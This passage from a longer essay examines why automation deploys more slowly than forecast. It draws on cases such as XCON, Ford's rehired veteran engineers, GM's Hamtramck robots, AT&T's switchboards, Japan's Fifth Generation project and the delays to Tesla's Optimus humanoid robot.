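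Maintaining XCON took more work as its rule base grew from about 750 rules in 1980 to about 3,300 by 1984 and 6,200 by 1987. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that about half the rules changed every year, which comes to some 3,100 changes a year, or about a dozen every working day. Before changing a rule, an engineer had to work out which others might apply in the same situation, and a mistake could spoil configurations that had been right. Digital eventually rebuilt XCON using a stricter method for organising its rules.

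Most of this expense did not come from tacit knowledge either. Digital's own engineers had designed the parts and could look up which ones fitted together. The rules changed because the company kept bringing out new products. XCON is better evidence about the cost of keeping written knowledge up to date than about tacit knowledge. That cost continues after deployment, so a forecast of the launch date would miss it. Other firms found it harder to justify, and Gill's 1995 follow-up of early commercial expert systems found that most were no longer in active use.

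### Learning from examples

In the same period, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky of the University of Illinois compared the two ways of getting at an expert's knowledge while developing a program to diagnose soybean diseases. They wrote one set of rules with a plant pathologist in the usual way, through interviews. They produced another by giving a learning program descriptions of 290 diseased plants with their correct diagnoses. On 340 new cases, the learned rules put the right disease first 97.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the pathologist's rules, because the examples had captured skill that the interviews missed.

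People still had to choose the 35 features that described each plant, such as the condition of its leaves. Modern neural networks remove much of that work. A network trained on labelled photographs adjusts millions of internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, and nobody specifies which features to use. Such networks now recognise faces and classify insects, two of Polanyi's examples of knowledge we cannot put into words. We can no longer safely conclude that a task will resist automation just because nobody can write down its rules.

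A model still depends on what the examples contain. Autor raised the possibility that learned systems would get things right on average while missing many of the most important exceptions. This could happen at the cold store. Suppose the store trains a model on 10,000 past deliveries, using records that include the air temperature, journey length and inspector's decision, but not whether the doors had just been open. Two trucks that arrive at −9 °C after five hours then look identical to the model, even though the inspector accepted one and rejected the other. If she accepted 70 percent of such loads, the model can match her decisions on those loads at most 70 percent of the time, however large it is and however many similar records the store adds. A sensor on the doors would raise that limit. A microphone might capture the sound of the box, which the inspector could never describe.

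Learning from examples solves the problem of knowledge that experts can demonstrate but not explain. It doesn't supply information that nobody recorded, even if an expert could have stated it in one sentence.

### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026 Ford executives described a failure that seems to be mostly of this second kind. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said the company had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted as TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought that feeding its design requirements into AI would produce a high-quality product. Over three years Ford had hired 350 veteran engineers, many of them former employees. They train younger staff, lead mandatory meetings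 to look for design faults, and have reprogrammed the AI tools.

TechSpot attributes the weakness of those tools to the departure of experienced engineers. Much of what they had learned over several generations of cars, often undocumented, never reached the training data. A list of design requirements specifies what a part has to do, but it may leave out how a similar part failed on an earlier model. A veteran could explain that failure to anyone who asked, so the knowledge is unrecorded but not tacit in Polanyi's sense.

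The dates don't fit well with the simpler story many news outlets told, as in Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the loss of expertise to a 2019 restructuring, which Ford's management presented as a way to reduce bureaucracy. If the hiring took three years, it began around mid-2023, before either of Ford's two AI inspection systems, which use cameras to spot defects and missing parts and which MENA TECH dates to January and December 2024. But Galhotra and Poon may have had earlier tools in mind, and Poon was talking about design requirements rather than cameras.

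Ford's own figures for the hiring also vary. In a press release on 25 June, Ford (2026) mentioned "roughly 300 veteran engineers" and did not blame AI. A later statement, which Rosenholtz quotes in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, refers to more than 350 specialists added "through internal promotions or new talent", so some of them had never left. Neither statement describes Ford dismissing 350 engineers, giving their work to software and then reversing the decision.

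The veterans' effect on quality is hard to isolate. Ford came first among mainstream brands in the 2026 J.D. Power survey of problems in the first 90 days of ownership, with 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles than the year before. But over the same few years, Ford replaced about two-thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing, merged those departments into one organisation and overhauled its software testing. The largest improvement was in infotainment, where better software testing may have mattered more than veterans of hardware design. Ford also remained the most recalled carmaker in America, although recalls partly reflect cars designed years earlier.

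Ford still uses AI. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that one of the company's camera systems runs in 33 plants and alerts workers to faults such as badly connected hoses. A camera can record everything the system needs for that check, but predicting how a new design will fail requires experience with old designs, which Ford had to get from people.

Ford had announced no dated goal for its quality systems, so we can't calculate a slip factor from this case, but it does suggest how unrecorded knowledge delays deployment. A company can install sensors, log its experts' decisions and have them correct a model's mistakes, but only while the experts still work there. Ford spent about three years rebuilding its expertise.

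Some information also takes years to appear. If a seal fails in a car's tenth year, the failure won't show up in the data until then, unless engineers can reproduce the wear sooner. Carscoops reports that Ford has extended its vehicle tests to the equivalent of 15 years or 225,000 miles. Programmers, by contrast, can often run new code within seconds, and the code records much of what they did. For any job that AI might take over, a forecaster can ask whether workers act on information that nobody records, and how long it would take to collect. That time could differ by years between two jobs that look equally difficult in a test.

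## Organisation: how plants and firms limit new machines

A new machine also has to fit how a company divides its work, such as who repairs a robot or who writes a customer's bill. Changing those arrangements takes time, even for a rich company whose machines pass their tests. General Motors (GM) had this problem in its car factories in the 1980s, and so did the American telephone company AT&T, which took most of a century to replace its switchboard operators.

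### General Motors' robot plants

When Roger Smith became GM's chairman in 1981, Japanese carmakers were winning American customers with small, reliable, cheap cars. Smith blamed GM's labour costs and planned to cut them by replacing workers with machines. According to Assembly Magazine, GM had 302 robots in 1980 and wanted 14,000 by the end of the decade.

GM's showpiece was the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985. According to a student project at the University of Texas, it cost $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles (driverless carts). GM expected the plant to eventually employ 4,500 people and make 60 cars an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985). Even this plant would therefore have had about 17 workers for every robot.

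Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) recounts a warning from Susumu Uchikawa, a Toyota adviser, that GM was overloading its Hamtramck plant with untested automation and a new workforce. In the plant's first year, painting robots sprayed one another, and GM had to send cars to an old Cadillac factory for repainting. Other robots smashed into cars or fitted the wrong parts, and the carts broke down. The lines stopped for hours while technicians looked for software faults. The monitoring computers produced more data than the workers could read, so nobody adjusted the robots in time. A year after opening, the plant was running at half capacity.

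The most colourful of these stories come from books about the car industry, but the plant's manager, Larry Tibbitts, confirmed the general picture. So much of the technology was unproven, he told IndustryWeek, that "just removing it improved production and efficiency". He gave most of the credit for the plant's recovery to involving employees in solving problems. Between 1986 and 1991 productivity rose 65 percent and faults per car fell 73 percent, although both gains look larger because the first year was terrible.

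GM also had a factory for trying out new equipment, the Vanguard plant at Saginaw, Michigan, but it came too late to help Hamtramck. Vanguard was a $52 million "learning laboratory" that was to make axles with 42 workers over two shifts. *'Learning laboratory' aims to perfect automation concepts* (Kochan, 1988) described the plant three years after Hamtramck opened. The machining area was fully running by then, but the assembly area had barely reached commissioning, and GM had not yet built the automatic system that would gather the parts for each axle.

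By late 1986 GM was scaling back its plans. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* that Saturn, GM's new small-car company, would start by making 200,000 cars a year instead of 500,000. GM had also intended to build its next family cars at separate work stations, with driverless carts carrying the bodies between them. The carts and their software were so far behind schedule that GM went back to an ordinary assembly line. Under the outcome codes for overreach, Saturn's plan counts as "cut back" and the cart system for those cars as "abandoned".

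GM's directors could have reacted sooner. Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* describes internal reports from 1985 that found four years of heavy spending had not reduced Japanese carmakers' cost advantage. Annual spending on new technology and automation had risen from $6 billion in 1983 to $10 billion in 1985, and the board kept approving more. The paper partly blames the board, where GM's own executives held up to 41 percent of the seats and members rarely disagreed openly. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare GM with companies whose equally deferential boards approved projects that worked.

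### What the programme cost

Published totals for GM's automation run from about $40 billion to $90 billion, mainly because they cover different years and different kinds of spending.

- **$40–45 billion** was the estimated cost of the whole modernisation plan, which included new car models as well as factories.
- **$42 billion** is the University of Texas project's figure for 1980 to 1987. It covers re-equipping old factories and building seven new ones.
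- **$45 billion** is what GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, said in 1986 that the company had spent "on the automotive business" since 1980. Later writers often treat this as the bill for automation. The analyst Maryann Keller gave a similar sum for 1980 to 1985, but hers included companies that GM had bought.
- **$90 billion** is Lean Blog's figure for ten years, without a breakdown.

The largest figure is probably close to GM's entire capital spending for the decade. In 1986 Alan Smith expected the company to spend another $34.7 billion by the end of 1989. Adding that to his $45 billion gives almost $80 billion, much of which a carmaker would have had to spend on tooling for new models even without robots. Hamtramck, the most famous robot plant, accounts for about 1 percent of the $45 billion. None of these totals shows what GM spent on automation alone, so nobody can use them to calculate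 its return on robots.

### NUMMI

In 1984 GM and Toyota reopened a GM factory in Fremont, California, as New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI). GM had closed it in 1982 after years of bad labour relations, with unexcused absence often above 20 percent. About 85 percent of the hourly workers NUMMI hired in its first 20 months had worked in the old plant, and they kept their union. Toyota ran the factory by its own methods. Workers helped write the detailed instructions for their jobs, rotated between tasks and had a duty to point out faults.

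The Christian Science Monitor called NUMMI "relatively low tech" and reported that it had the highest productivity and quality of any GM plant in the country. With the same number of workers, it made almost twice as many cars as the old Fremont factory had. But the gap in automation was smaller than usually described. GM's senior manager at NUMMI said the plant was 10 to 20 percent less automated than a typical GM factory making similar cars, and its body shop had 170 robots.

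In 1986, John Krafcik compared four plants, including NUMMI, at the start of a long study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan needed 16 hours of labour for a standard set of assembly tasks and had 45 assembly defects per 100 cars. GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed 31 hours and had 130 defects. NUMMI performed nearly as well as Toyota's Japanese plants. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* cites a separate comparison in which NUMMI took 21 hours per car and Volvo's Uddevalla factory in Sweden took 40.

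NUMMI and Hamtramck differed in so many ways that their results can't isolate the effect of robots. NUMMI made a small car that Toyota had designed and already knew how to build, while Hamtramck made large luxury models. Toyota's managers had also run that kind of production system for years. NUMMI tested applicants for three days, and those applicants had few other options at union wages. Hamtramck was a new factory, while NUMMI used a building from the 1960s.

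Like Hamtramck, which ran at half capacity, NUMMI was slow to reach full production. A year after its first car, only one of its two shifts was at full production. NUMMI's managers had chosen a slow start so that new workers could learn the system, whereas Hamtramck's engineers were trying to make the equipment work. Good organisation did not guarantee a profit. In 1988 NUMMI ran at less than 60 percent of capacity because its cars sold poorly.

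### How much automation explained

A large sample of plants is better evidence than a comparison of two. In *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing*, MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992) used the MIT study's data on 62 factories that made non-luxury cars. They measured automation as the share of welding, painting and assembly steps that machines performed, which averaged about 24 percent. They also scored each plant's organisation, giving high scores to plants that kept few buffers, trained their workers thoroughly, used teams and let workers check quality and solve problems. They call this "lean" production, as opposed to traditional mass production.

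Automation had a correlation of −0.67 with the hours of labour per car, so it accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in hours between plants (the square of the correlation, assuming a straight-line relationship). Organisation, with a correlation of −0.59, accounted for about 35 percent. For defects, automation accounted for about 17 percent and organisation for about 40 percent. These shares can't be added together, because lean plants also tended to have more automation. Part of the link between automation and hours follows from the definition, since a plant spends no direct labour on a step that a machine does.

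Splitting the plants at the average for automation and for organisation gives four groups:

| Type of plant | Hours per car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, less automated | 41 | 104 |
| Traditional, more automated | 30 | 79 |
| Lean, less automated (very few plants) | 35 | 73 |
| Lean, more automated | 22 | 49 |

Among traditional factories, the more automated plants needed 11 fewer hours per car, and among lean ones they needed 13 fewer. These averages don't support the popular moral that robots were useless without Japanese management. Traditional and lean plants with similar automation differed by less, six to eight hours. Organisation made more difference to quality than automation did, with a gap of about 30 defects compared with about 25.

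MacDuffie and Krafcik go further and conclude that a plant must be lean to use high levels of automation effectively. Their best evidence is six factories that led on both productivity and quality. These factories were only slightly more automated than the next best plants (36 percent against about 30) but scored far higher on organisation. But all six belonged to Japanese companies, so anything else those companies had in common could also explain the result.

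Car design is one possible explanation for NUMMI's advantage. MacDuffie and Pil's *The International Assembly Plant Study* explains that the researchers adjusted for a car's size and options, for absenteeism and for how many parts a plant made itself. The last adjustment matters a great deal. In 1986 GM made 11.7 cars per employee and Toyota 57.7, but GM made over two-thirds of its own parts, so the raw figures exaggerate the difference in efficiency. But the researchers had no good measure of how easy each design was to put together in final assembly, so some of NUMMI's advantage may have come from Toyota's designers.

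In *From Fixed to Flexible*, MacDuffie and Pil (1996) used the study's second round, in 1993 and 1994, to track how 43 factories had changed over about five years. The number of robots, adjusted for output, rose by 60 percent. After allowing for other factors, they found that more automated plants had fewer defects in the second round, but not in the first. They think companies had learned to choose better equipment, drop the machines that broke down most and train people to use the rest. Some of the removed machines had been failing as much as 30 percent of the time.

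Final assembly changed much less, with machines doing 1 percent of the work in the first round and 2 percent in the second. Better-run plants had not found it worthwhile to automate this work, and Tesla ran into trouble when it tried to automate final assembly for the Model 3 two decades later. Reorganising a plant doesn't make a machine economical if it is unsuited to the job, though it helps people use machines that are good enough.

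### AT&T's switchboards

Telephone operators originally connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that could do this. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and didn't replace its last local operators until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why the change took so long.

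For part of the first 30 years, automatic switching was not good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved money nor improved service. About a decade later, automatic switching could match operators on speed and errors, and in 1917 the company recommended it for large cities. For AT&T, the capability date was therefore closer to 1917 than 1889. Independent telephone companies had used Strowger's system much earlier, especially in rural exchanges that struggled to staff a switchboard all night.

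AT&T also had to change almost everything around the switchboard. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped in emergencies, so the company had to find other ways to do this work. It needed new telephones, directories and sometimes buildings. It also had to teach customers to dial, and some resented doing the operator's job. Regulators had to approve any change in prices.

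A small detail such as the numbering system could obstruct the whole scheme. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number. A dial had only ten positions, so nobody could dial a name. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the digits, so that callers could dial the first three characters of the exchange's name. Feigenbaum and Gross think that dial service might have been impossible without this simple idea.

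### Why one working machine may not pay

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to explain why a company might leave a working machine on the shelf. Suppose a company has several activities, such as billing and repairs, and all of them depend on one shared task, which here is switching. Each activity costs 1 to start with. Automating switching saves α/2 on each activity, and automating the activity's own work saves another α/2. The company also saves β on an activity if its work and the switching use the same method, because the two then fit together. The cost of each activity is:

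- 1 − β if everything is manual
- 1 − α/2 if only switching is automatic
- 1 − α − β if everything is automatic

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, replacing the operators alone would raise costs from 0.80 to 0.85, even if the machine were free and worked perfectly. Replacing everything would cut costs to 0.50, but the company would have to pay for changes throughout the business, so it may be sensible to wait until the machines improve or the market grows. Automating only the switching never pays if β is larger than α/2.

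The model assumes that mismatched methods are expensive, so evidence for this has to come from elsewhere. Feigenbaum and Gross found much of it in AT&T's archives. They also used census records to compare smaller cities, before and after they switched to dialling, with cities that had not yet switched. After the switch, the number of operators fell by nearly half, the number of clerks and mechanics rose, and electrical engineers partly replaced electricians. These changes fit their account of a company reorganising around a machine, although a census taken every ten years can't show the order in which they happened.

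Organisation explains less of the remaining 60 years. Once AT&T knew how to convert an exchange, it could do the same elsewhere, but small towns had little to gain. A network with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, so a town with 100 telephones has 4,950 and a city with 45,000 has more than a billion. Operators therefore became much harder to manage as a network grew, and large cities gained the most from machines. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least begun to convert, compared with 7 percent of those outside the top 500.

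AT&T's monopoly does not seem to explain the delay either. Britain and Australia had state-owned telephone services with different rules, and their transitions also took decades. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia's transition lasted from 1912 to 1991.

The length of the deployment lag depends heavily on the scale of deployment being forecast. Counting from 1917, AT&T took two years to open its first dial exchange, about 13 to convert a third of its network, 23 to convert 60 percent and 61 to finish. A 1940 warning in Congress that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years" was right about the direction, but AT&T took another 38 years to convert its last exchange.

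In 1990 the economist Paul David described how many factory owners moving from steam to electricity first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, which drove the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and their share reached half roughly two decades later.

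### Delay and prevention

Organisational obstacles usually delay useful machines rather than keep them out permanently. Companies can retrain people, copy a rival or wait until an old building needs replacing. Hamtramck later had more than 1,100 robots, according to Automotive Design & Production, over four times as many as at its troubled opening. Weber reports in *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City* that GM has recently added robots designed to work alongside people at the plant, now called Factory Zero. The robots had also improved, so better organisation doesn't fully explain the plant's greater use of them.

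A selection effect probably makes this pattern look stronger in the historical record than it is. Historians write about dial telephones and electric factories because they eventually succeeded. They are much less likely to write about a machine that no company ever managed to fit into its work.

A programme or company can also fail while the technology spreads. GM gave up driverless carts in the production of its new family cars, and its share of the American market fell from 46 percent in 1980 to 35 percent in 1989, but robots kept spreading through the industry. A forecast for the industry should therefore give less weight to permanent failure than a forecast for one company's project.

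Some technologies avoid most of the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that farmers adopted hybrid seed corn quickly where it suited local conditions, because they could plant it without reorganising their farms. Antibiotics spread fast for the same reason. The argument that institutions will set the pace for AI depends on how many of its uses require organisations to change how they work, as automating the telephone switchboard did.

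Before deployment starts, a forecaster can count the other activities that would have to change if a machine took over a task. If there are many, the forecaster should expect widespread use later, even if the machine already works. The first use may still come early, because a new company can organise itself around the machine from the start. Independent telephone companies were running automatic exchanges while AT&T was still studying them.

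## Hardware: custom computers and robot bodies

A company that reorganises around a new machine still needs one worth buying. In the 1980s, Japan's government and several American firms built special computers for AI, and ordinary computers overtook them. When that happens, developers can usually move their software to the cheaper machines. But robot software can't do physical work without a body, and nobody yet sells a cheap robot hand that matches a person's and lasts for years.

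### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched a ten-year project to build what it called a fifth generation of computers. Earlier generations had differed in their electronics, starting with vacuum tubes and then transistors, but the fifth was to be built for reasoning. *Aim of the Project*, a summary by the project's research institute, ICOT, puts "logical inference using knowledgebases" at the centre of the plan.

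ICOT chose logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules, much as in an expert system, and the computer works out what follows from them. Each use of a rule is one logical inference. A typical workstation of the time performed about 100,000 inferences a second, and ICOT wanted between 100 million and one billion. It planned to reach that speed by having many processors apply rules at the same time.

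The applications in the early plans were just as ambitious. In 1981 the planners described a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90 percent accuracy, and computers that would understand speech and pictures.

ICOT first built single-processor machines, which its researchers used as workstations, and in 1988 it demonstrated a system with 64 processors. It then produced five models of its Parallel Inference Machine. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum, the PIM/p had 512 processors and the PIM/m had 256. The museum describes the system as the fastest and largest in the world for knowledge processing. At their peak, the big machines exceeded 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the planned range. Masayuki Fujita, John Slaney and Frank Bennett used a theorem prover on the PIM/m to settle several open questions in algebra.

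*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers, not counting subcontractors. In fiscal 1991, some 500 employees of computer manufacturers were working on the project as subcontractors.

The project ran close to schedule, taking eleven years instead of ten, a slip factor of 1.1. The eleven years included a final year of integration and evaluation. The official verdict was that the project had met its objectives "to a certain extent". An American panel led by Edward Feigenbaum, the promoter of expert systems, credited ICOT for its parallel computers but found that it had done little to advance AI itself. ICOT had dropped its language and speech goals or left them to others. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the research, complained in 1992 that critics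 had first called the goals reckless and now blamed the project for missing them.

Under the outcome codes for overreach, the prototype therefore counts as "achieved later", by a year, and the applications as "cut back". Neither code covers the main commercial failure, which was that almost nobody bought the hardware, even though it was built roughly to plan. The annual budget fell by half in 1992, from ¥7.2 billion to ¥3.6 billion, and a two-year follow-on project began in April 1993. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls the outcome disastrous and wrongly says the government withdrew all funding in 1992.

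The follow-on project is good evidence of what had gone wrong with the hardware. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* records that its researchers moved KL1, the project's language, to ordinary Unix computers using a system called KLIC, which translated KL1 programs into C, a language that nearly every computer could already run. This made KL1 independent of the machines they had spent a decade designing for it. ICOT closed in March 1995.

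### Why ordinary computers caught up

Suppose a special computer would be *k* times as fast as an ordinary one if both existed today, but takes *t* years to build. If ordinary computers get faster by a factor of *g* each year, the advantage left on delivery is:

*k* / *g*ᵗ

From the mid-1980s, ordinary processors got roughly 50 percent faster each year, so *g* was about 1.5. A design that began with a tenfold speed advantage would be only twice as fast as its rivals after four years of development, and slower than them after six. The designers can switch to newer components during development, but every redesign takes time and money, and a small project has less of both than a company selling chips to a mass market.

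Better software also reduced the need for special hardware. In his 1990 Berkeley dissertation, Peter Van Roy asked whether logic programs could run as fast as conventional ones. His compiler, which translated logic programs into processor instructions, brought some small programs close to the speed of C on an ordinary chip.

Slower progress in ordinary chips would have helped ICOT sell computers, but it probably wouldn't have made its applications succeed. To run programs on hundreds of processors, ICOT gave up part of what had made logic programming attractive for AI. In Prolog, the best-known logic language, a program that reaches a dead end automatically goes back and tries another rule. Undoing choices across so many processors is hard to coordinate, so programs in KL1 couldn't go back once they had chosen a rule, and programmers had to write the search themselves. The bottleneck for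 expert systems was missing rules, which faster inference didn't supply.

### Lisp machines

American companies made a similar bet on Lisp, the main language of AI research in the United States. Lisp programs constantly check what kind of data they are handling and reclaim memory they no longer need. In the 1970s, researchers at MIT designed a computer with circuits for these tasks, and two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., grew out of their laboratory. Xerox and Texas Instruments also sold Lisp machines.

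Manufacturers had built perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988. If designing a processor costs $20 million, a company has to recover about $2,900 on each machine if it sells 7,000, but only $20 if it sells a million. Sun and other makers of general-purpose workstations had a larger market, and good Lisp compilers soon became available for their machines. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993. Daniel Weinreb, one of Symbolics' founders, blamed the company's management as well as competition from workstations.

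The collapse ruined suppliers, but their customers could often run the same kinds of program on cheaper computers. The length of Symbolics' decline is therefore a poor measure of how long automation was delayed. Switching from specialized to general-purpose computers can even help users deploy sooner.

### Moravec's paradox

No such substitute exists for a robot's body. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed what is now called Moravec's paradox, that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that natural selection has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort and underestimate their difficulty. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

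The evolutionary explanation is difficult to test, and the paradox draws attention to the most striking contrasts. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. The paradox is still of some use as a warning that how hard a job is for a person is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a robot.

When Google DeepMind (2026) released its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July, a robot with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* also lists success rates of 44 percent for tying a rubbish bag and 32 percent for using a dustpan. Most adults would hardly notice a difference in difficulty between the two bulb tasks, but to screw a bulb in, the robot has to line up the thread and respond if it catches. This is similar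 to fastening bolts in car assembly, where Bernstein's analysts thought robots would cross-thread them.

People rely on touch to handle objects, and many engineers assumed that robots would need it too. One roboticist designed a set of challenges partly on that assumption, including inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he describes visiting the company Physical Intelligence and learning that its robots did these tasks with cameras alone. Someone had operated the robot by remote control hundreds of times, and a model had learned from the recordings. He had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do. Touch may still matter for speed, or for objects the hand hides from the camera, but robots can do more without it than he had thought.

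### Why wear can matter more than price

A robot that can do a job must also do it cheaply. Suppose a robot's body costs *P* and lasts *L* hours, its hands cost *H* and last *h* hours, supervision costs *S* an hour, and the robot works at a fraction *v* of a person's speed. The cost of producing what one person does in an hour is:

(*P*/*L* + *H*/*h* + *S*) / *v*

A hypothetical robot has a $30,000 body that lasts 12,000 hours, or three years of two shifts a day, and a $5,000 pair of hands that lasts 1,000 hours. It works a third as fast as a person, and one supervisor at $30 an hour looks after five such robots. Each robot costs $13.50 an hour, made up of $2.50 for the body, $5 for the hands and $6 for supervision. It needs three hours to do what a person does in one, so an hour's worth of human work costs $40.50, more than the $30 an hour that Bernstein's analysts assumed for a car worker.

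Even if the body were free, this cost would fall only to $33. Hands that lasted 5,000 hours would reduce it to $28.50. These figures are invented and leave out electricity, computing and repairs to everything except the hands, but they show why a robot with a low purchase price isn't necessarily cheap to use. A durable hand is also slow to develop, since engineers have to run it for thousands of hours to find out what breaks.

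### Humanoid targets and deliveries

Tesla has set many target dates for Optimus, its humanoid robot. Elon Musk announced the targets below, all of which came due by the end of 2026.

| Date of statement | Target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Possible sales to other companies by the end of 2025 | Missed; now expected around the end of 2027 |
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots built in 2025, with an internal plan for about 10,000 | In January 2026 Musk described Optimus as still in research and development |
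| January 2025 | Deliveries to other companies from the second half of 2026 | Now expected around the end of 2027 |
| March 2025 | About 50,000 robots built in 2026 | Production has started; Tesla has not disclosed its output |

In October 2026 Tesla began making Optimus at the former NUMMI plant in Fremont, California. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, reports that Tesla designed the first line to make a million robots a year. Musk said that reaching 20,000 a week, about the same rate, would take at least another year, and that nobody should expect large sales in 2027. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) notes that the company's update gave no figure by which to measure the launch. By December, Musk was saying that large-scale production could come around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach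 Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

In April 2024, the original date for outside sales of Optimus was about 20 months away. If sales start at the end of 2027, they will have taken 44 months, a slip factor of 2.2. The Model 3's production target had the same slip factor, but the Optimus figure is provisional and could grow. Musk called the original date only a possibility, so it was a weaker commitment than the one in Tesla's letters about the Model 3.

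*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists three reasons Musk gave for delaying deliveries: the hands, durability and the AI. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the hands need custom gears that must keep working for years. Tesla's managers said they had largely settled the design of most other electromechanical systems. A shortage of working hands would delay the completion of robots even if every other part arrived on time.

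Other manufacturers have delivered more. The Chinese company AgiBot aimed to make up to 5,000 robots in 2025 and made about 4,000, some of them on wheels. But laboratories, showrooms and training centres buy humanoids too, so delivery figures don't measure deployment. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over some 1,250 hours. That is regular factory work, but it is less than a year of one full-time job. The forearm, which is crowded with motors and wiring, was the part that failed most often.

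### Results from November 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's next robot model on 10 November. DeepMind, the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz had tried the model on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid took metal parts from randomly filled bins and put them in trays in the order the cars needed them (Abel, 2026, *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*). It succeeded 96 percent of the time.

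Mercedes-Benz's lines are a much harder setting than a laboratory, but DeepMind presented the trial as a proof of concept, not a deployment. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how quickly the line moved. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether the robot kept pace with a worker. Abel adds that people make almost no mistakes in this job.

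Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes for each of ten tasks and could keep only its notes and code. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

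GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at the toy piano, the abacus or fitting a part onto a moving cart. Yet across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model put any laundry in the washing machine and left it there. This pattern fits Moravec's paradox, that tasks people find easy can be hard for machines. Simulated fingers don't wear out or break, so the score doesn't measure durability. Neither result includes the hours a robot ran between repairs or the cost of replacing its parts.

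Robot software is improving very quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a benchmark of 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 percent, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot, and it unfolded a T-shirt, which every earlier model had failed to do in 143 valid attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that general language models now outrank every dedicated robot-control system, though robots remain slow and most real-world benchmark tasks remain unsolved. If the recent pace holds, within a year the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one such benchmark, for about $12 each. At $30 an hour, $12 buys 24 minutes of a person's time, so a robot might still cost more than a person for short jobs.

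### Which deployments need new equipment

A software update can give every existing robot a better model, but it can't increase the number of robots. If Tesla built a million robots a year and each lasted three years, its fleet would level off at three million. Working two shifts a day at a third of human speed, those robots would do the work of two million people, about a sixth of the number employed in American manufacturing. Robots that lasted longer or worked faster would raise that limit. Other manufacturers would add to it, but they would first have to build factories and supply chains.

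Using AI to write software, analyse data, handle insurance claims or answer customers by phone requires no new kind of machine in the workplace. The user already has a computer, and the model runs in a data centre. Data centres use specialised AI processors, which manufacturers already produce in volume, although a shortage could still slow widespread use.

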